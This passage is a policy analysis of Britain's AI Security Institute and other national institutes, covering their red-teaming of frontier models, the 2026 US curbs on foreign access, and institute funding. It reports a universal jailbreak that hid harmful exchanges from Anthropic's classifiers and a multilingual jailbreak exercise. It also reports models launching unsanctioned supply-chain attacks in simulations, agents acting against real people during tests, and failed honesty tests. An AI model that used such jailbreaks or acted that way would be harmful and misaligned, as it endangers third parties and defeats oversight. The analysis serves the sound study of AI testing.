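Anthropic has described the clearest case. It protects its models with "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block attempted jailbreaks. It gave several early versions to AISI and the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to attack. The testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers. Anthropic writes that this discovery led it to "fundamentally restructure" the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness, rather than just block that one attack. Other findings led to smaller repairs.

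This is level 3 of the influence scale, and the evidence is better than a company's praise for a partner usually is, because Anthropic had to admit that its earlier design was flawed and had little reason to invent that. But outsiders can't tell how much credit belongs to Britain, or whether British or American testers found the crucial jailbreak. Anthropic mentions "government red-teamers" (people who attack a system in order to improve it) without saying which government they worked for. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the improvements to CAISI's work "in partnership with" AISI.

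OpenAI's repairs of 2025 also belong at level 3, and here the account does separate the two institutes. Without AISI, somebody else might well have found some of the flaws, since OpenAI had other outside testers and ran more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns. Other flaws would probably have stayed hidden for longer, because few people can read the monitors' reasoning or attack a system all day without losing their account. But OpenAI notes that malicious users would also have found some of these flaws much harder to discover. The flaws AISI was best placed to find may therefore have been among the less urgent ones, at least until attackers improved.

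The same account reports that CAISI, the US counterpart, found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI closed them within one business day. So a quick repair doesn't show any special British influence, because OpenAI fixes serious flaws when competent people report them.

GPT-6.2 Astra is a harder case. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI tested an unreleased version of the model from 10 to 13 November 2026. On 17 November OpenAI released the model with a "Critical" rating for cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. According to Thesis9, OpenAI said it launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access.

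Astra would probably have received the rating even without AISI's tests. OpenAI's framework calls a model Critical if it can, for instance, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Zero Energy tests something very close to this, and AISI says its results support the rating. But while Astra was still an upcoming model, OpenAI had already written that its own preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical level, and that it had scaled up testing of its safeguards in response. AISI may have made OpenAI more confident or affected how tight the safeguards were, but the dates alone can't show whether it did. AISI's access and published results still make this a solid level 2.

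AISI also studies how models behave, not only what they can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety document for the model, has separate sections for AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment (whether it does what people intend) and monitorability (how well overseers can follow what it is doing). In 2025 Anthropic let AISI study the alignment of an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5.

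Late September 2026 offers a tempting case that I would leave off the scale.

On 28 September, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, launched unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. News came the next day that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including on honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). A safety institute would like to influence decisions to withhold a model, but AISI's finding concerned a different model, and the timing of the two announcements is almost no evidence of why OpenAI made its decision.

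None of these cases reaches level 4. Anthropic and OpenAI had asked the testers to attack their safeguards, and fixed the safeguards that the testers broke. The closest thing to a real conflict was over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic launched without giving AISI the access it wanted.

### What a government tester adds

Private evaluators now do much of the same work as the Institute, sometimes from inside the companies. Anthropic has let staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, work inside the company, and OpenAI has also embedded outside assessors. A tester who sees a company's daily work can notice things that examining a finished model would never reveal, such as a warning that managers ignored.

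Even without that kind of access, SecureBio, a private group that studies biological risks, has produced some of the best evidence that testing changes a model. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the model's release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version, with the outer layer of biological filters switched off, that rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had always refused them, so the change strengthened a second line of defence. Still, we know how the model behaved before and after SecureBio reported the problem, which is more than AISI or the developers have published about most of the repairs made in 2025.

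Anthropic says governments bring expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack and how). Some of that knowledge is secret. A government scientist with the right clearance might recognise that a harmless-looking answer supplies the step on which real weapons programmes have failed, while a private tester might see nothing wrong. This advantage is difficult to check from outside, because companies have reason to flatter governments about it and the best examples would be the least likely to be published.

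A state can also act on the results at home. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes officials trying out frontier models to defend public-sector systems. These measures make Britain more resilient but don't give it influence over a developer such as OpenAI. For many voters, that resilience may be the better reason to fund the institute.

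A government tester can still be careless. CyberScoop reports that agents running on models including Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against real people during AISI's own tests in July 2026. AISI has since changed its security and, to its credit, published an investigation in October into why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. But a developer deciding whether to give AISI its most dangerous model with the safeguards off now has good reason to ask how AISI would contain it.

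### Credibility without constraint

A sceptic could say that AISI lends developers a government's credibility and gets no authority in return. A company can announce that British experts examined its model, and customers may take this for approval, even though the experts could not have stopped the release. OpenAI lists greater adoption of AI among the results of its work with the two institutes, and says that outside analysis builds trust in its systems. The UK government also wants to build trust and to highlight AISI's "world‑leading technical work", so neither side has much incentive to discuss the institute's limits.

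The tests can't justify approving a model in any case. Raconteur, a business publication, reports the criticism that institutes in different countries use different methods, so nobody can use their results to declare a model safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have themselves complained about inconsistent standards. A common method would help customers compare models, but developers might also train their models to do well on its tests.

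AISI's defenders have a decent reply. The institute publishes results that developers wouldn't want to advertise, such as its finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks, and it said plainly that its Zero Energy results don't describe the model with safeguards on. Anthropic did rebuild its classifiers. If AISI refused to test models it couldn't block, they would be released on the same day with more vulnerabilities. Refusing would make sense only if losing the credibility that AISI's testing gives them pushed developers to accept binding rules, which seems unlikely because private evaluators are ready to step in.

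The reply is strongest for flaws that developers want to fix. It is weaker when AISI finds a serious problem, the company disagrees and the launch goes ahead. AISI could then publish its findings, but it would be criticising a company whose next model it hopes to test. Outsiders cannot tell whether, or how often, the wish to keep access to models has softened a report.

It would help if AISI published more detail about its tests. SecureBio gave the dates on which it got access, delivered its first findings, received a revised model and filed its final report. AISI could do the same for each test and add how many serious flaws were still open at launch, without describing them. A developer that had fixed everything would lose little by agreeing to this, so customers could take a refusal as a sign that some flaws remained.

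## How Washington cut and restored foreign access to frontier models in 2026

Events in 2026 showed that AISI needs the consent of both the developer and the American government to test an unreleased model. In June, Washington barred all foreigners from two Anthropic models. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American agencies had examined them. Washington reversed both decisions within weeks, so the year offers some evidence of how valuable Britain's niche is when Washington objects.

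### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model for the general public, on 9 June. It supplied a more limited group with Mythos 5, the same underlying model with certain safeguards lifted (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig). In the weeks before the launch, AISI, the US government and private testers spent a total of thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

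At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter in which the US Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

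*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what went wrong. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had shown a way around Fable's guardrails that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic then refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It added that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

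AISI's tests couldn't settle this argument, because failing to find a universal jailbreak doesn't rule out a narrow one. Still, Washington acted on what was reportedly a single company's demonstration, even though British specialists had spent weeks attacking the safeguards in dispute.

Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, had his government lobby the White House over the weekend, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. A source close to President Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption. An administration official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", according to an article reposted as Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). Britain did not get an exemption, but these accounts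 rest on unnamed American sources, so they are weak evidence of exactly what it asked for.

According to the Post, Starmer wanted access for British nationals and companies. If so, June was an imperfect test of the niche strategy. Skill at testing models is a good argument for giving testers access, but a much weaker one for giving it to the hospitals and financial firms that had built Fable into their work. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a lesson unrelated to exemptions, saying in Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) that countries will be at fault only if they fail to diversify.

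European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at that week's G7 summit in France, but they did not discuss the directive and reached no conclusive outcome, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI.

Washington relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, more than 100 of them according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that the exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. For a few days, any British staff at these organisations could therefore use a model that was still unavailable to the British government.

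On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and deal with them. ITPro adds that the company tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

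Britain got Fable back at the same time as everyone else, so it is hard to see any effect of its lobbying. Washington had other reasons to lift the curbs. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, had urged it to do so, and Rozenshtein notes that a long ban on a leading model could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. While Britain was still asking for special treatment, City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that any rollback was more likely to be global.

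### Why the order caught allies and Anthropic's own staff

The Commerce Department used an export control, a rule requiring government permission to supply a product or technology to foreigners. It imposed the rule through an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers linked to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Before June 2026, it was not known to have used export controls on a particular frontier model.

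Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. An order limited to those countries would not have affected Britain, but Commerce applied the requirement to all foreign nationals. It defines these as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as entities not incorporated there. The requirement therefore covered AISI testers in London as well as Russian intelligence officers.

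The order covered Anthropic's foreign staff because of a rule on "deemed exports". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, if a company lets a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco open a controlled model's weights, it has legally exported them to Canada. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

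It is much less clear that *using* a model counts as an export. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never receives the weights. The Harvard essay notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce might answer that access eventually gives away the technology, because a foreign company can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies. But its deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though people can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the existing rules didn't cover it.

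These doubts did little to help an ally in practice. Anthropic complied within hours. One customer filed a lawsuit on 23 June, and the controls ended a week later. If a court had ruled against the Commerce Department, Washington might have looked for a better statute, and in September it limited foreign access without any export order.

### A request instead of an order

An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of testing before general release, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). According to RUSI, the government would see the models before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold would determine which models were covered. Later in June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI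 did so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without AISI's tests, which at first looked like the company's own decision. The Financial Times reported that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology firms. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

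Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold their new models back from AISI until the US government had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Anthropic declined to comment, but it had announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and had said that it was coordinating with the government on admitting others. So the decision of 1 September probably wasn't entirely Anthropic's own.

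The report came at an awkward time for Britain. Two days earlier, its new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had met Trump at the United Nations. On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the developers were American companies, and Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The second reason is fair, because a model that is good at finding software flaws is most dangerous to those who haven't yet patched theirs. AISI's problems with containing agents in July can't have helped its case either. But giving a model to a government laboratory under agreed security is very different from releasing it to the public, and AISI had been looking for weaknesses that would worry the Americans too.

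The official also said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with AISI's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release, unless American agencies had finished with those models first. If they had, the policy would not necessarily shut Britain out completely, but it could still take up the time when testing is most useful. For example, if a developer shares a model 30 days before launch and the American review takes 25, only five days remain for British testers to find a flaw and for the developer to fix it. By comparison, AISI's work with OpenAI on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025 lasted months.

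Washington needed surprisingly little to get its way. The June order rested on a legal theory that many lawyers doubted, and in September a request was apparently enough, at least for Anthropic. RUSI had warned that governments can also compel what companies offer voluntarily, and Anthropic had strong reason to cooperate after recently losing its two best models for 18 days.

### Why Washington relented in October

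On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. American developers could again show AISI their models before release "without running afoul" of the administration, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal had some practical effect, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra the following month.

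*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, for the reversal. But the lobbying doesn't explain why Washington agreed. It may have valued AISI's tests, wanted to please an ally, or decided that the restriction no longer served American interests.

AISI's expertise can't be the whole explanation, because its testers were about as good in September, when Washington wanted to keep them waiting, as in August and October, when they had access. Expertise could still have mattered by giving Narayan a good case to make once Washington was ready to listen. The following evidence would help separate these explanations.

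| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests are useful | American agencies or developers asked for AISI to come back | AISI gets models too late to influence them, and nobody in Washington or at the companies objects |
| Alliance politics | Other close allies got access at the same time, whether or not they had good laboratories | An equally close ally with a weak laboratory stayed shut out |
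| American interests | American agencies had finished securing their own systems, or Washington relaxed the rule for all foreign testers | AISI got new models before the American review was over |

Very little of this evidence is public. The White House didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about the change. On 9 October, two days before the news, Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Reuters suggested that Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements seemed to be softening. If Washington had become keener on testing in general, Britain may have benefited from a shift it did little to cause.

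Britain doesn't seem to have kept quiet about AI regulation in exchange for access. Narayan was due to say in a speech on 12 October that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce tighter rules on reporting AI-related security breaches. Burnham had promised to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while Trump wanted American developers largely to police themselves. Britain could still have made a private concession on something else.

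Anthropic offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but the export order took that access away within days. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would get it back. Unlike Britain, the EU has a law that lets its AI Office demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI finds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Neither Britain's expertise nor the EU's legal powers protected them from the ban in June.

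The reports of the October reversal mention only Britain. Even if the EU were still waiting for access, that wouldn't show that Britain regained it because of AISI's skill. Britain is also a closer intelligence partner of the United States and has no law comparable to the EU's to enforce against American developers. Comparing two close intelligence partners with very different laboratories would be more informative. If both got the same models on the same day, the quality of their testing probably had little effect on the decision.

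### A favour or a return for useful work

On the pessimistic reading, AISI's access is a favour from Washington, which withdrew it without needing to show that AISI had done anything wrong and did not promise that the restored access would last.

The other reading is that Washington restored AISI's access because it valued the institute's work. In May the US government had announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside updated ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It could therefore have had every major American model examined without Britain. Officials may have thought a second group of testers would find things their own had missed, or they may have seen little harm in humouring an ally.

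Both readings could be partly true, since a government is more likely to grant a favour to a country it finds useful. But being useful did not put Britain in a position to insist on access. If AISI had threatened to stop testing American models, Washington would have lost little, while Britain would have lost its early warning of what those models could do to British networks.

The October reversal looks like level 2 on the influence scale, even though Washington had resisted. If Narayan's lobbying changed American policy, it was a considerable diplomatic success. But the reversal only restored permission for the kind of access that AISI had in August, and did not itself require any developer to change a model or a safeguard.

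If developers published the dates on which American and British testers received each model, a regular gap of a few weeks would suggest that the US-first rule still applied in practice. A developer that postponed a launch so that British testers could finish would be better evidence of AISI's value, because it would be giving something up to hear their findings. A case in which AISI found a serious flaw in a model that American agencies had already cleared would be stronger evidence still, because the developer would have to decide whose judgement to follow.

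## The institutes of Canada, France, South Korea and others

Britain's quarrel with Washington was over early access to American models, which few other governments had. Canada, France, South Korea, Japan, Singapore and Australia have also set up safety institutes, which work with AISI in an international network. There is little public evidence that any of the six regularly gets access to frontier models before release. Any influence they have on developers comes mostly from studying models already on sale or free to download.

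### What each government set up

Canada created its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Britain's taskforce had started with more than three times as much. *Question Period Note* (2025), a ministerial briefing from Canada's innovation department (ISED), describes a central office that handles policy and foreign partnerships while other bodies do the research. CIFAR, a research organisation, funds projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses.

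The council's 13 projects include work on deepfake detection, robots and autonomous agents. CIFAR has backed ten small, speculative projects and two longer ones, one on fabricated material in the courts and one on AI models that handle dialects badly. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) puts CIFAR's awards for 2025 at C$2.4 million. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that CIFAR also put C$1 million into AISI's Alignment Project. That is roughly 2% of the fund.

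So far, the Canadian institute (CAISI, the same initials as its American counterpart) looks more like a research funder than a testing laboratory, but that may be changing. The institute published its first blog post, on what evaluators should disclose about their tests, in July 2026, according to its website, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the National Research Council had recently advertised for staff to evaluate frontier models. Canada's 2026 AI strategy gives the institute C$50 million for "transparent evaluations", according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. If that is in addition to the launch budget, it doubles the institute's funding.

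France took a cheaper route, inaugurating INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025 without creating a new legal entity. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) describes INESIA's mission as bringing together existing organisations: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a state team with expertise in regulating digital services. LNE alone had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, according to LNE (2025).

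INESIA therefore had experienced testers on its first day, but it is hard to say how many people work for it or what it costs, because its researchers belong to the member bodies. In September 2026, Inria launched a research programme on AI evaluation worth €13.5 million (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026), but that figure is not INESIA's budget.

INESIA presented its work at a science day on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after it opened. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and manipulation of public debate. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. On the same day, they and the French data protection authority released PANAME, an open-source tool that checks whether a model has memorised personal data (Lausson,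 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*).

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a state-funded electronics research centre. The institute has the strongest legal basis of the three because the country's AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for such a body. The law makes the institute harder to close, but it doesn't oblige American companies to give the institute unreleased models.

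| Institute | Began | Form and announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | Office in the innovation department; C$50 million over five years, and C$50 million in the 2026 strategy |
| France | January 2025 | Four existing public bodies under joint direction, using their own staff |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of the research centre ETRI |
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body |
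| Singapore | May 2024 | A university centre founded in 2022 with S$50 million, later named as the national institute |
| Australia | Early 2026 | Government institute; A$29.9 million |

### Who gets a model before release

When Canada's institute opened, Ottawa had not decided whether it would seek to assess systems before release, a senior official told The Logic. The institute has since signed a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere, whose models appear to fall below the frontier threshold. ANSSI's account of INESIA's work mentions no early access to any model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency tested Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but it got access late, according to *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026).

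Access after release is still useful. Developers can patch a closed model's safeguards while people are using it, so an institute that finds a weakness in a released product can get it fixed. But the institute has lost the chance to influence whether the company releases the model, and it has no prototypes to attack while the design is still easy to change.

In November 2026, Canada and France signed the Paris call for AI safety and security with four other governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to permit some independent testing of their models. But Scott (2026) notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promise, and that neither Google nor Meta signed. Anthropic and OpenAI already let private evaluators test their models, so they could claim to be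 keeping the promise without giving the Canadian or French government anything. The call remains at level 1 on the influence scale until one of these companies hands over a model it would otherwise have withheld.

Canada may have a better chance of working on unreleased models through Britain. On 13 October, two days after the news that AISI could again test American models early, the two countries renewed their partnership on AI security. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. A Canadian seconded to AISI could in principle work on an unreleased model if the developer agreed. After September, asking Washington too would be prudent.

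### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

The institutes first agreed to cooperate at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco that November: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Some were represented by a government office, which allowed Australia to join before it had an institute. The founding text, ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as technical organisations that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them.

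In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name (MLex, *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*, 2025). Britain became the coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The change may also have made it easier to keep all the members in the network. Britain and the United States had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes, and governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to run a test.

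(Schwab and colleagues report that Canada's institute has taken almost the same new name. The British and Canadian governments were still calling it the Canadian AI Safety Institute in October 2026, so this could be a confusion with the network.)

Since then the network has met in Seoul and produced a best practice document, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. Common methods are useful because two laboratories that test the same model differently can get different results and not know why. But a government can't use measurements alone to decide how much danger to accept. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation across the twenty jurisdictions they studied, only six of them in binding law. The great majority of the provisions that call for safety testing name the test without setting a threshold, a benchmark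 or a condition for failure. The network could make these tests much more reliable and still leave undecided what a developer should do when its model fails one.

### Testing two models in ten languages

One of the network's joint exercises asked whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore's institute led it, and the network presented results at the Paris summit in February 2025. The participants took the following steps:

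1. They chose two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large from France's Mistral AI and Google's Gemma 2, so they didn't need the developers' permission.
2. They translated test prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and kept English for comparison. This produced more than 6,000 new prompts.
3. They covered five kinds of harm: breaches of privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, infringement of intellectual property, and jailbreaks.
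4. They had another AI model judge the answers, and had people check its judgements.

Several countries supplied the languages. Canada, for instance, has contributed Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the network's multilingual tests, according to ISED's briefing.

The participants found that the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. They also found that the AI judge was more reliable in some languages than in others, which matters more than it might seem. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer to 4% of prompts in both English and Telugu, and that the judge catches three-quarters of these in either language. In English it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers, and in Telugu 10%. (These numbers are invented.) The measured rate of harmful answers would be

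English: 0.75 × 4% + 0.02 × 96% ≈ 4.9%

Telugu: 0.75 × 4% + 0.10 × 96% = 12.6%

The model would look more than twice as dangerous in Telugu, although it behaves identically in both languages. A developer that believed the result might make the model refuse more Telugu requests, including harmless ones. Fluent Telugu readers could spot the mistake by checking a sample of the answers.

The main lessons were therefore about method: translations need to fit the culture as well as the words, human reviewers need clearer instructions, and researchers should test the judge before trusting it. Neither Mistral nor Google is publicly known to have changed a model in response, and neither had much reason to, since the exercise was designed mainly to improve the tests. The exercise was useful science, but the weights were already public, so it required nothing of a developer and doesn't count as level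 2 access either.

A later exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led those on cyberattacks. As the participants stated, they again focused on how to run such tests rather than on ranking the models.

### Should each institute master one subject?

Low (2025) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Navigate the AI Duopoly* that countries which can't match the superpowers in computing or data should specialise, and offers Singapore as the model. For safety institutes, this would mean, for example, that Singapore works on languages and France on cyber risk. The network's members have specialised a little. They divided the work in the agent exercise, and Canada and Australia jointly lead the network's research on AI-generated content. France's INESIA, by contrast, covers four subjects.

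The case for specialising seems strongest for languages. A large developer can hire plenty of French or Korean speakers, but it has less commercial reason to hire experts in how people phrase fraudulent requests in Kiswahili, and it may not know that its automated judge is failing in that language. A national institute can find such experts more easily, and it doesn't need secret access to a model to use their expertise.

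Cyber risk is harder to divide up among institutes. ANSSI defends French government networks, so it may know about weaknesses that no developer would think to simulate. But a second institute would have to build something comparable to AISI's Zero Energy, and without early access it could only confirm what the developer, AISI and the Americans already knew. An institute that specialized in agents would face even more competition, because private evaluators such as METR work on them full time.

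Specialists would also need someone to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues' Canadian interviewee thought Canada's voluntary code carried little weight because the major frontier developers haven't signed it, and did not expect a general AI law. Singapore has proposed baseline safety tests and eventually an accreditation system, but the proposal places no duty on developers. France is better placed. ANSSI says that INESIA's work supports the implementation of the EU's AI Act, so a serious French finding could reach the Commission's AI Office, which has legal powers over developers. INESIA could then influence developers without powers of its own, provided it persuaded the office to act.

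### Duplication and domestic expertise

A critic could fairly describe much of this work as diplomacy. The smaller institutes attend the same meetings, contribute to the same documents and repeat tests that richer laboratories do better. Membership also lets a government show that it takes AI safety seriously while committing very little. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying instead to gain influence in AI security by promoting its institute's expertise.

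Duplication can still be useful, though, if institutes use different methods. Suppose each of five institutes has a 30% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If they all run the same test in the same way, the probability stays close to 30%. The common methods the network is seeking would help institutes compare and check results, but five institutes that all followed the best practice document exactly would tend to miss the same things. They should probably agree on how to report a test, as the Canadian blog post proposes, but use more varied methods to attack models.

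The other reply is that a country needs people who understand frontier models even if no developer listens to them. In June 2026, the US government said Fable 5 was dangerous and Anthropic said the problem was minor. An allied government without technical staff could only choose whom to believe. Expertise also helps a government decide which AI systems to buy and how to protect its networks from others. ANSSI says INESIA's findings feed into its security recommendations, including those for deploying AI agents, and PANAME gives French organisations a tool they can run themselves.

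Late access is much less of a handicap for this purpose. Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, and an institute in Ottawa or Seoul can download one and use it to attack copies of its own government's systems without asking Anthropic or Washington. Well-resourced attackers may have had the same abilities for half a year by then, but many more attackers would be about to get them, and the institute could tell hospitals and ministries what to fix first.

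## Research talent in London, Montreal and Paris

A safety institute has to recruit from the same small pool of researchers as the companies it tests. London, Montreal and Paris each have many of these researchers, and the British, Canadian and French governments hope this talent can give them influence over frontier AI safety.

A hub could affect a frontier developer in four ways. The developer might adopt safety methods developed at the hub. Some researchers might join the government, as they have at AISI. Employees might press the company from inside. A state also has legal authority over any laboratory on its soil, even a foreign-owned one. The first three depend on researchers' choices, so a government can pay for a hub and still have little say in how researchers use their influence.

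### People are easier to find than compute

MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced where authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had studied and were working as of 2022, treating them as roughly the top fifth of the field. About 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, while 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. The remaining 30% or so worked in other countries, which together have about 18% of the world's AI compute. These figures are four years old, but they suggest that middle powers start from a better position in talent than in hardware.

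Keeping talent is expensive. In 2017 Canada announced C$125 million for a national AI strategy, largely to attract and keep researchers in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million to LawZero, a safety laboratory in Montreal, according to LawZero (2026). The New York Times reported in 2025 that Meta had offered one 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years.

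| | Amount | Equivalent in Anthropic's compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI strategy, 2017 | C$125 million | Less than a day |
| Canadian and German commitment to LawZero, 2026 | Up to C$300 million | Two days |
| Meta's reported offer to one researcher, 2025 | US$250 million | A little over two days |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | £400 million | Five days |

(The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate for the third quarter of 2026, a little over $100 million a day, and recent exchange rates.)

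Public money is less futile than the table suggests, because very few researchers get offers like Meta's. If LawZero spent all C$300 million on 100 researchers who each cost C$500,000 a year, the money would last six years. But LawZero also needs compute, which can use up a budget quickly. A project to give the Canadian developer Cohere computing capacity in Canada costs C$725 million. Government of Canada (2025) describes it as the first project to receive federal funding under its scheme.

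### How a method from London reached ChatGPT

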